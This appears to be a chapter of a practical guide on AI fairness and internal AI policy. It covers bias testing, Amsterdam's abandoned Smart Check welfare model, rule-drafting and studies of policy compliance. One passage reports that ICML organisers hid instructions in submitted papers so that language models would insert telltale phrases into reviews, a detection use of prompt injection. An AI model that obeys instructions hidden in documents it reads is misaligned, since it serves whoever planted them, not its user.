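People are excluded from a service when an AI system misreads them or they can't use it. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual for teams that build AI systems, describes a voice recognition system that learned mainly from male voices and fails to understand women. Another example is a model that uses social media posts to decide where to send disaster relief and overlooks people without internet access. This second failure is harder to notice. A woman knows something went wrong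 when the voice system misunderstands her, but nobody records an error when a village that posted nothing gets no help.

People can also miss out when AI makes work easier or better only for others. The council might buy licences for its ten grants officers and none for its receptionists, who then spend their mornings explaining automated letters to callers. A trainee officer may lose more, because trainees used to spend a year working out incomes and learned from it how to recognise hardship in a bank statement. If AI takes over that work, a trainee's first real case may be one that the AI couldn't handle. Rules can also keep people from benefiting. At MemberOrg, some staff avoided AI for fear of breaking the guidelines.

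Each kind of exclusion needs its own remedy, because inviting people to a workshop won't make the software read the cleaner's payslips correctly, and improving the software won't train the trainee.

### Listing people who never touch the system

A list of affected people usually starts with the users, who in the council's case are the officers. To find the others, the council can follow one application from start to finish and ask at each step who does the work now, whom the result affects and who has to deal with a mistake. For the cleaner's application, this adds her son, the neighbour who helps her with the form, the advice charity that would handle an appeal, and the trainee, none of whom will ever log in to the system.

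The Amsterdam handbook similarly tells developers to begin a bias analysis by imagining which groups a system might harm. People mostly imagine harm to groups they already have in mind, so this method can miss others. An advice charity that sees refused applicants every week can probably add several groups in an hour.

### Asking people who don't use the service

The council's records cover only those who applied. One way to find out who is missing is to compare the records with the local population. Galdón-Clavell (2026) did this for Barcelona's public employment agency in *Applied and Filtered*. The agency's analysts use a commercial platform to search for candidates and then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data included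 none.

The missing people may never have registered, the searches may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the data set. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell which. Comparing the data with the population can show that a group is absent, but someone has to ask to find out why.

Finding out who might be excluded is harder than asking users. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes a standing panel of residents who have signed up to answer the city's surveys. They reply at high rates because they are already interested, which also makes them a poor source on people who aren't. In May 2023 a partner organisation, Digital Rights House, went to parks and community centres instead and talked to a handful of residents about the city's algorithms. So few people can't show how common a problem is, but even one can tell the council about a problem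 it could not find in its records, such as a form that times out on an old phone. The council could also ring twenty people who started an application and never finished it.

### Testing errors by group

The council can count errors among people who do apply, but an overall error rate may hide a large difference between groups. For example, the system might wrongly fail 2% of applicants with regular pay and 12% of those with irregular pay.

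| Applicants | Number | Wrongly failed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Irregular pay | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |

The tenth of applicants without a steady wage account for 40% of the wrongful failures, and each is six times as likely to be wrongly failed as an applicant with a steady wage. A manager who sees only the overall 3% rate may miss this and be satisfied.

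A random check could easily miss this. If an officer re-examined 200 applications, only about 20 would come from people with irregular pay. Two or three of those would typically have been failed wrongly, but there is an 8% chance that the officer would find no wrong failures among them. Checking 200 applications from each group would typically find about 24 wrong failures among people with irregular pay and 4 in the other group.

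The choice of measure also matters. American auditors often divide one group's success rate by that of the most successful group, and treat a result below 0.80 as a warning sign. If all 10,000 applicants deserved a grant, 88% of those with irregular pay would get one, against 98% of the rest. The ratio would be 0.90, which passes. The council would see the sixfold difference only if it also compared the failure rates, which are 12% and 2%.

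Overall averages can hide gaps within smaller groups, as they did in Barcelona. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, 7.43% of women reached the shortlist against 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications or experience, which may explain some of these gaps. An auditor who keeps dividing people into smaller groups will also find some gaps by chance, about one in every twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level of significance.

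Organisations often don't know which groups people belong to. Deleting sensitive details from the data makes bias harder to measure and doesn't remove it, because other details, such as postcodes, can stand in for the deleted ones. In 2024, the Dutch student finance agency found a way to check for bias without knowing each student's origin. The national statistics office supplied group-level figures on the origins of students the agency had checked, and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, analysed them. Even a good result may not settle whether a system is lawful. According to *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical tests match the legal test for discrimination.

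An error test also misses people who gave up on the form. Suppose the system fails 120 out of 1,000 applicants with irregular pay, or 12%. If 500 more had abandoned the form, it would have failed 620 out of 1,500, or 41%, but the official figure would still be 12%.

### Keeping another route open

No test finds everyone the system might exclude, so people also need a way to reach the council without using it, such as a telephone line or a counter. This gives the cleaner the hearing she may be entitled to anyway, and can also reveal faults. If officers note why people ring, thirty calls in a month about payslips will point to a problem that the council's tests missed.

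The second route has to use a different process. If the officer on the phone types the cleaner's answers into the same software, it will misread her pay again. The route also helps only people who suspect a mistake, and an applicant who is wrongly refused in confident official language may believe the refusal.

Some systems reduce the risk of excluding people by automating only approvals. An Amsterdam system checks the answers of self-employed people who apply for benefits against other records. It approves about 5% of applications without an employee's involvement, according to the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website. If staff handle everything else, a mismatch delays an application but doesn't cause its rejection. People with inconsistent records still miss out on faster approval, which is a milder form of exclusion.

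### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam went much further with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. When the city began designing the model in 2019, caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and applicants might have to wait longer for money they needed.

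The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. It also wanted to treat people more fairly than its caseworkers did. Officials knew what failure could look like. The national government had resigned in 2021 after authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

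Smart Check scored each application on 15 data points, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. Since Smart Check gave advice and could not refuse anyone, the harm it could do was to put innocent people through an investigation.

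The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the joint investigation, notes as a problem that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was partly subjective.

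### The benefit recipients' objection

In autumn 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, its members advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. The model used variables such as year of birth, which the members considered discriminatory. It processed a lot of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. And the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

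According to the members' letter, about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and a rate that low makes wrong flags hard to avoid. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a check that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 49 honest people, more than the number of fraudsters. Smart Check was also used to find serious mistakes, so it had more than 3% to find, but the same problem arises whenever most applications are fine.

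The team removed year of birth and some other variables and carried on. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported it, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. Amsterdam's elected councillors had even less say, as they first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

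### The bias that the city found and corrected

In May 2022 the team ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

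Whether a model is biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

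Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden each group equally.

That choice has a drawback, because the second measure is the first multiplied by the fourth. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% is 17.7%. If the model kept flagging each group at its current rate, it could reduce the non-Dutch burden to 13.7% only if no more than 26% of its flags on them were wrong. About 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants would still be wrong, and they could fairly complain that the city was investigating them on weaker evidence. Lighthouse Reports describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they need investigating. But the mathematics only rules out equality on every measure at once, so a more accurate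 model could still narrow several gaps together.

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Non-Western applicants whose applications had real problems counted for less, and those whose applications were fine counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western applicants. On the old data, the two groups ended up with almost equal shares of wrong flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

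But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a similar problem, arguing that a model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

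### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, starting in April according to the city's records, or June according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

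The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers, which would mean that nobody could compare the two directly.

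"Inconclusive" may be a reasonable description of the bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same 22% gap. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the extra investigations happened because the threshold was too low, since the model had learned from data in which suspicious cases were far too common. Raising the threshold would have been easy. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

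De Koning wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing. De Zwart recommended in early November 2023 that the city give up, because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and nobody had shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the elected council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

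### Whether the process worked

This could be seen as a success, because the city tested the model on old cases before using it on new ones, limited the pilot to a few months, and stopped when it could not rule out discrimination, even though its own staff wanted to continue. Many organisations would have found it hard to abandon four years of work. The city also gave its code to journalists and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. But the city stopped after nearly 1,600 people had gone through the system, and outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. Groot Wassink said other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending a biased algorithm.

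The Participation Council's members had reason to see the consultation as a failure, because they had told the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for their opposition. They don't deserve full credit for predicting it, since people who oppose a project for several reasons will often be right about one. Their argument about proportionality is more important because it never depended on the test results. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have searched every applicant's data to find a small number of problems. The city treated the members' advice as a list of faults to fix, but removing year of birth didn't address whether it should be using the model at all. The members could influence which variables the model used but had no power over the decision to go ahead.

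De Zwart objected to the idea itself and thought no adjustment could make it fair. Amnesty International takes a similar view. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk profiling by governments, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. Van Trigt also notes that there is little evidence that such systems work. Smart Check gives this view some support, since correcting for nationality made matters worse for parents. But the city tried only one correction, on a model with unsuitable training data and probably the wrong threshold. The same conflict between measures of fairness also arises when caseworkers, rather than software, flag one group more often than another.

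The first two readings can both be true. The tests found bias that a less careful city would have missed, but the city should still have answered the Participation Council's objection before building anything more. Having the elected council vote in 2022 on whether to profile applicants at all would have taken very little effort.

Smart Check shows that a model can pass a bias test on old data and then show a different bias in use, so a test before launch is not enough. One case can't show how often this happens or that every such model would fail, and Amsterdam was not typical, since few other cities would have tested as much. The evidence also has gaps. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on the city to run its analyses, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The public register is even less reliable as a record. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, marks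 the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats most groups more equally than the existing method.

### Human decisions exclude people too

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers. The city had tested them too, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, complained that stopping was therefore "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

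A recent case from the Dutch benefits agency UWV supports their complaint. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports on an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the agency's fraud unit. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44% of the files and 74% of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per person as everyone else in the files. The analysis did not establish whether the cases were equally serious, and nobody carried out the further research it recommended. But current and former staff described racist remarks in the unit, and one member of parliament blamed the agency's "own people" rather than its systems.

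The objection is right that an organisation should compare AI with the people who do the job now, not with an imaginary fair official. If the council's officers wrongly refuse 15% of applicants with irregular pay, software that wrongly refuses 12% of them would exclude fewer people.

The council may still have good reasons not to buy the software. Officers and software may exclude different people. Amsterdam's first model would have moved the burden of wrong investigations from Dutch applicants to migrants and from women to men, and a better average would not have helped the people who newly bore it. A model that learns from officers' past decisions may also copy their prejudices. The council could also spend the money in other ways. One Amsterdam councillor thought the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person, while de Zwart asked why it didn't build an algorithm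 to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city has since taken a small step in that direction. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes a system, in use since July 2025, that identifies qualifying requests for local tax relief, although residents still have to apply and an employee makes the final decision.

An organisation that takes the objection seriously should test its staff the same way it tests its software. The council could take 200 past decisions on applicants with irregular pay and 200 on other applicants, have a second officer decide them again without seeing the first decision, and compare the results. It can do this before talking to any supplier, and if it finds that officers misread irregular pay too, it can correct their guidance straight away. After Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it promised a report on bias among its caseworkers,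 but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

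## Turning answers into written rules

By this point the council knows what it wants from AI, which decisions people should make and which applicants its software might fail. But these answers are in the minutes of several meetings, and an officer who joins next year won't read them. The council needs written internal rules on who may use AI for what, under which conditions and with whose approval. Many organisations write down what they care about but not what anyone has to do.

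### Values, principles and rules

DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, wrote its *AI Policy* (2026) for its own team. The policy contains values, principles and rules. "Human judgement remains central" is a value, something the organisation cares about, but nobody could show that a colleague had broken it. The commitment to "apply caution and judgement" before uploading outside files is a principle, because it guides the decision but leaves it to the person uploading. The ban on uploading assembly participants' personal data is a rule, because anyone who saw what a colleague had uploaded could tell whether they had broken it.

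A simple way to test a written rule is to give two people the same facts separately and ask each whether anyone broke it. Suppose a council grants officer refuses forty applications in a morning on an AI system's recommendation, without opening any of the applicants' letters. If the council's policy is that human judgement is central, one manager may think the officer complied, since a human made every refusal, while another may disagree. If the policy is that an officer must read the applicant's letter before refusing, both managers will conclude that the officer broke it.

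Values and principles are still useful because they explain why a rule exists and guide staff when no rule fits. They become a problem when an organisation has nothing else, as with MemberOrg's first guidelines, which left employees to judge the risks alone. It is also unfair to discipline someone for breaching a value that their manager interprets differently.

### From a workshop answer to a rule

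Suppose the grants officers ended their workshop by agreeing that "AI must not decide who gets a hardship grant". This conflicts with the council's plan to let AI pay clear cases of up to £200. When the head of the team asks what they meant, they say they objected to AI refusing people and had no complaint about fast payments, so the rule should be about refusals.

A usable rule has seven parts. The table shows a first draft of each.

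| Part | The council's first draft |
|---|---|
| Who | Everyone on the grants team, including temporary staff, and any software working for it |
| Which task or decision | Refusing a hardship grant |
| Which system and data | Any AI system, using only the application and the council's own records |
| What condition | An officer has read the whole application, including the letter, and makes the decision |
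| Whose approval | A manager's, if the request is for more than £500 |
| What record | The officer's name and reasons, and any AI recommendation the officer saw |
| What exception | None |

The next step is to try the draft on a borderline case. The cleaner asks for £400 for a cooker, and the software can't read one of her bank statements. It emails her for a better copy, she misses the email, and after 14 days it closes her application as incomplete. She has no cooker and no officer has read her letter, yet the supplier could say that the software has refused nobody.

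The council can repair the rule by defining "refusing" to include closing an application or paying less than the applicant asked for. The second half of the definition also prevents the software from treating her as a clear case, sending her £200 and closing the file. But the new definition is slightly too broad. If someone submits the same form twice by accident, an officer now has to read the letter again before anyone can close the copy, so the rule needs an exception after all. The repaired version might read:

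> Only a grants officer who has read the whole application, including the applicant's letter, may refuse a hardship grant. Refusing includes closing an application and paying less than the applicant asked for. A manager must approve the refusal of any request above £500. The officer records their name, their reasons and any AI recommendation they saw. AI may use only the application and the council's own records. Software may close an exact duplicate or an application the applicant has withdrawn. These rules bind everyone on the team, including temporary staff. If it is unclear whether an action counts as refusing, only an officer may take it.

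Even this version would miss a harder case. If the software ranks applications by need and the month's money runs out on the 20th, the people at the bottom get nothing, although nobody has refused them. The council could add that officers handle applications in order of arrival unless an officer moves one forward. But it can't keep adding sentences for ever, so the last sentence of the rule supplies a default for cases the council didn't foresee.

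### PolicyCraft

In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups write better-supported rules when they argue about cases like these. PolicyCraft is a website where members of a group propose, criticise and edit rules together. Anyone can attach a case to a rule and label whether the rule, as written, allows it, forbids it or leaves it unclear. Everyone can then vote on whether the case should be allowed, whatever the rule says. If the label and the majority vote don't match, the site shows a warning that the rule may need editing.

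People may disagree about a rule because they read its wording differently or because they want different things. Separating the label from the vote helps distinguish the two, and editing the rule can resolve only the first.

The researchers tried the system in two university courses, where students wrote rules for their own use of generative AI. In each class, they randomly assigned students to the full system or to a version without the case features, though students using that version could still mention cases in discussion. Both versions started with the same three rules. Students began with 45 minutes in class, then had to take at least seven actions in the system during each of three further periods. On the third day, they voted on which rules the course should adopt.

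| | Class 1, no case features | Class 1, full system | Class 2, no case features | Class 2, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Average entropy of votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A rule had "majority support" only if votes for it exceeded votes against it by more than half the number of students in the group. In a group of 20 where everyone voted, a rule needed at least 16 votes in favour. In the first class, 74% of the rules from the full system met this standard, compared with 23% from the simpler version. In the second class, the figures were 73% and 37%.

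Entropy measures how divided the votes were. If *p* is the share of votes for a rule and *q* the share against, its entropy is:

−(*p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q*)

Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. An entropy of 0.64 means a split of about 84% to 16%, and 0.47 means about 90% to 10%. In the second class, the splits were about 89% to 11% and 95% to 5%. Low entropy means only that students agreed with each other, so a rule that everyone rejected would also score 0.

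Cases can expose gaps in a rule. One starting rule let students use AI freely for coding assignments if they acknowledged it. In an attached case, Priya copies in a block of AI-written code, notes that an AI assistant helped, and later can't explain what the code does. The rule allowed this. In the second class, the full-system group's final version added that students should show they understand any code AI produces. The other group's version only specified where to put the acknowledgement, so Priya would still have complied.

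Students with the full system also found it easier to see why others agreed or disagreed, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. They weren't much more likely to have a specific case in mind when they wrote or edited a rule (58% against 53%), but they more often had in mind a case that somebody else had raised (32% of edits and new rules against 19%). The website seems to have helped students use each other's cases more than it got them to think in terms of cases.

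University students who had not taken part were less impressed. They rated the successful rules without knowing how each set had been written, and their scores showed no statistically significant difference between the sets. Some liked being able to look up whether a particular use was allowed, while others found the case-based rules too long to keep track of. One instructor thought the case-based rules were much better, and the other found it hard to say which set was better. Both instructors had to merge and shorten the rules before using them.

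The results are weaker than they look from the percentages. Only 68 students took part, and because they influenced one another, the study is closer to a comparison of two pairs of groups than of 68 individuals. Two of the researchers taught the courses. In the second class, the full system produced only one more successful rule than the simpler version, so most of the gap in percentages comes from failed proposals in the group using the simpler version. Those students had fewer kinds of action available to meet their quota, which may have led them to propose rules they didn't much care about. Above all, the researchers measured support for the rules on the day of the vote and didn't check whether students later followed them.

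It is still good evidence that a group can settle more of its disagreements by discussing cases. The method needs no special software, so the council could write ten cases on cards and ask its officers to vote on them before anyone drafts the rules.

### Two policies compared

DemocracyNext's policy is for a small team that writes a lot, while the Australian Government's *AI policy guide and template*, also from May 2026, is a starting point for any organisation to adapt.

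| Part | DemocracyNext | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff, contractors and associates | Employees, volunteers, contractors and board members |
| Task | No AI first drafts of substantive research | Each organisation screens its own proposed uses |
| System and data | A list of approved tools and a list of data never to upload | All AI systems, with no list of data |
| Condition | A team member reviews and verifies all output | Testing and a risk assessment before use |
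| Approval | "Light-touch" approval for new tools | A committee approves high-risk systems |
| Record | Staff tell colleagues about AI use in shared documents | A register of approved systems |
| Exception | AI note-takers for accessibility reasons | The committee reviews disputed and prohibited uses |

DemocracyNext's most useful rules are about data. Staff may never upload personal data about assembly or research participants, confidential messages from funders, personal health or financial information, or anything they received under a confidentiality agreement. An employee can check a file against that list in a minute. The policy also names an AI lead, who must review the policy at least once a year.

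The rule on first drafts is harder to apply. AI may not produce the first draft of "substantive research or thought-leadership content", but it may help with ideas and edit drafts that people have written. If a researcher dictates twenty minutes of rough thoughts and asks AI to turn them into prose, two colleagues could reasonably disagree about who wrote the first draft. Requiring that "a person writes every paragraph before AI edits it" would settle the case, but it might also rule out a sensible way of working. The ban on external content that "feels like AI soup" is even vaguer. Editors can use it to judge drafts, but it would be a poor basis for giving an employee a formal warning.

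The Australian template is more thorough about responsibility. Every system needs an accountable person before the organisation adopts it, and screening sorts each proposed use as normal, elevated or prohibited. The template also requires staff to report incidents, for which DemocracyNext has no procedure. But a manager who filled in only the organisation's name would leave staff unsure whether they could paste a customer's letter into a chatbot. The organisation has to add the parts on what AI can and can't do and what data staff can put into it, both of which are on the government's own checklist in *Create an AI policy*.

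The template also excludes rule-based automation from its definition of AI. Without some limit, the policy would cover every spreadsheet. But the policy would probably not cover the software that kept cancelling Australian jobseekers' payments after the law changed, or much of robodebt. A council that adopts the template could extend the policy to any software that makes or recommends a decision about a person.

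Other templates contain contradictions that a single test case would reveal. Open Org's *AI Usage Policy* sorts uses into green, yellow and red zones. Performance evaluations are yellow, so a manager may use AI for them with human review, but employees' personal information is red, so nobody may put it into AI. A manager can hardly evaluate someone without using personal information about them. The template also bans AI from "final" hiring and firing decisions, which leaves open whether it may reject nine-tenths of applicants at an earlier stage.

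### What written rules leave unanswered

Few organisations publish their internal AI policies, and the published policies vary a lot. In *AI Policy in Practice*, Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025) compared the policies of news organisations and universities and found large differences even within a single sector. Universities are the best-studied case because they publish so much.

*Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 694 documents from 101 American universities and found nine recurring rules. The most common, telling students to check with their instructor, appeared at all 101 universities, and 96 had a rule on disclosing AI use. A typical university had six documents from four offices, so a student might have to combine several to get an answer.

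Turning answers into written rules works only if the person asked gives an answer. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied 15 invented cases to the written rules of 20 Australian universities, giving 300 combinations. The rules clearly prohibited the student's conduct in 40.0% of them, possibly prohibited it in 32.3%, and allowed it with conditions in 9.0%. In the remaining 18.7%, Poudyal could not defend any answer based on the rules. For a student who used AI to find sources and then checked them independently, 16 of the 20 universities fell into this last group.

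Missing defaults explain much of this, because a single sentence stating a default, whether yes or no, can settle many cases. The formal policies of Curtin University and RMIT University didn't cover generative AI in any of the 15 cases. Curtin's guidance added that students need written permission, which left only one case unanswered. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements but gave no default for courses that had none, which left ten cases unanswered.

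All 20 universities' rules gave the same answer in only one case, where the assignment explicitly banned AI. That result is almost true by definition, but it shows that a specific instruction can settle what general policies leave open. A second person classified a quarter of the combinations and agreed with Poudyal's verdict on only 57.3% of them. This makes the exact percentages less reliable. It also suggests that the rules are unclear, because if two careful readers disagree so often, a student working to a deadline has little chance of interpreting them correctly.

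### Whether people follow the rules

People can't follow a rule they have never heard of. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) found that 41 of 65 respondents in one software organisation knew of no AI policy, and 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details. Only six knew the policy and said they followed it. The survey didn't establish whether a policy applied to every respondent. *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025) found that software companies most often relied on training sessions to get engineers to follow their rules, which at least makes engineers aware of them.

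Knowing the rule isn't enough either. The best evidence comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. In 2026 it had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The organisers imposed the ban only on reviewers who had said beforehand that they preferred it or would accept either rule.

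Some reviewers broke the rule anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers that would make a language model insert two specific phrases into its review. The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, and rejected 497 papers that some of these reviewers had submitted. The method was easy to evade and mostly caught people who pasted a paper into a model and copied its output.

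Kim, Deng and colleagues then surveyed participants anonymously for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, while 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one prohibited use. People who broke the rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

The survey can't show that people obey bans better than conditions, because reviewers who wanted to use AI were more likely to be under the permissive rule, and the survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the rules. The permissive rule was also less clear than the ban. Under the permissive rule, 40.7% of reviewers used AI to check a paper's technical correctness, which the rule neither allowed nor prohibited. ICML's full policy prohibited asking AI for a summary of the paper, but the short version for reviewers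 left this out and allowed AI to "help understand the paper".

Kim and colleagues' randomised experiment provides stronger evidence that the choice of rule affects behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned one of the two rules to reviewers who would accept either, then ran a sample of their reviews through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as written by humans, against 35.4% under the permissive rule. Such programs make mistakes, but they should make similar ones in both groups. The ban therefore reduced AI use but did not come close to ending it. The choice of rule made almost no difference to papers' scores or chances of acceptance.

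Scientific journals have had less success with disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy, and found that AI-assisted writing grew equally fast in journals with and without one. That finding is a weaker criticism of the policies than the title implies, because nearly all of them allowed AI and only required authors to declare it. The policies failed mainly at getting authors to do so. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI use in the sections that the researchers searched. Some journals collect declarations in cover letters instead, so the true number is higher, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

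### How wording affects honesty

Authors may not declare their use of AI because they expect a declaration to count against them. Mehreen and colleagues interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers about the nine rules and found the same fear. Some students hid their use of AI when a rule called it dishonest to present AI's work as one's own. One didn't ask for permission in case the answer was no while everyone else kept using AI. Students reacted better to a rule that made them accountable for errors in what they submitted, and several said they already checked AI's output.

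These are 40 people's accounts of their own behaviour, and the study did not test how students responded to different wordings. But the explanation is plausible for workplaces too. An officer who has to confess to using AI has a reason to keep quiet. That reason is weaker if every case form has a box marked "AI used for: summary, letter, nothing", because filling it in is routine. The box also records what the AI was used for, whereas several teachers found a bare admission of use too uninformative to be useful.

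Rules about accountability can give employees more responsibility than the law allows. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) provides a notice for employees whose computers are running an AI agent. An earlier version told them they remained responsible for anything the agent did. The researchers removed this because it could misstate the law in countries such as France, which limits what employees owe their employers for mistakes. The council can require officers to check AI-written letters, but it can't make them bear the council's liability.

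An organisation also doesn't need staff to disclose every use of AI. According to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*, the department's staff must disclose AI use in four situations, including when the output significantly influences a decision and when no subject expert has reviewed it. The second condition is easier to apply because staff can usually find out whether an expert reviewed the output, but they may disagree about what "significantly" means.

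### Bans or permissions with conditions

The main advantage of a ban is that it leaves fewer borderline cases. Reviewers under ICML's ban did not have to work out whether checking a proof counted as judging a paper. Some reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey also feared that any permitted use would gradually expand.

The main objection is that a ban can push AI use out of sight, where managers can't help people do it safely. Other reviewers in the same survey argued that an unenforceable ban punishes only honest people. A ban can also hurt the people who need the tool most. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports that five of eight blind and partially sighted software professionals whose companies banned generative AI admitted using it secretly. One participant in the study found it impractical to switch between windows to read a chat message while colleagues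 waited in a meeting. The sample is too small to show how common secret use is, but these cases illustrate why even a ban needs an exception.

The better choice depends mostly on whether the organisation can see the act it wants to prevent. A ban on AI refusing grants works well because each refusal leaves a record, and the council can set its software to accept refusals only from an officer's login. The council can't see an officer typing a question into a chatbot on a phone, so it would do better to provide an approved tool, allow summaries and draft letters in it, and ban only the most harmful act, which is entering applicants' details into any other tool.

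Conditions also work better when they concern something visible. "Use AI to polish but not to judge" concerns a reviewer's thinking, which others can't see. In ICML's more concrete example of good practice, reviewers write down a paper's strengths and weaknesses and their overall judgement outside the AI tool before using it to polish the text. The council could similarly have its software hide the AI's recommendation until the officer has entered a provisional decision.

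### How precise a rule should be

Precise rules make treatment more equal, because the answer depends less on which manager someone asks. They also let staff act without asking. But they go out of date, as DemocracyNext's list of tools soon will, and they can tempt people to get around them while technically complying. For example, an officer who knows that refusals above £500 need a manager's approval might suggest that an applicant ask for £490. A long list of rules is also hard to remember, as outside raters complained about PolicyCraft's rules.

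Broad principles fit on one page and cover cases that nobody foresaw, but they hide disagreement. Everyone at the council's workshop could agree that AI should "support officers' judgement" while half of them thought this allowed a score and half thought it didn't. They would discover the disagreement only after someone had used a score.

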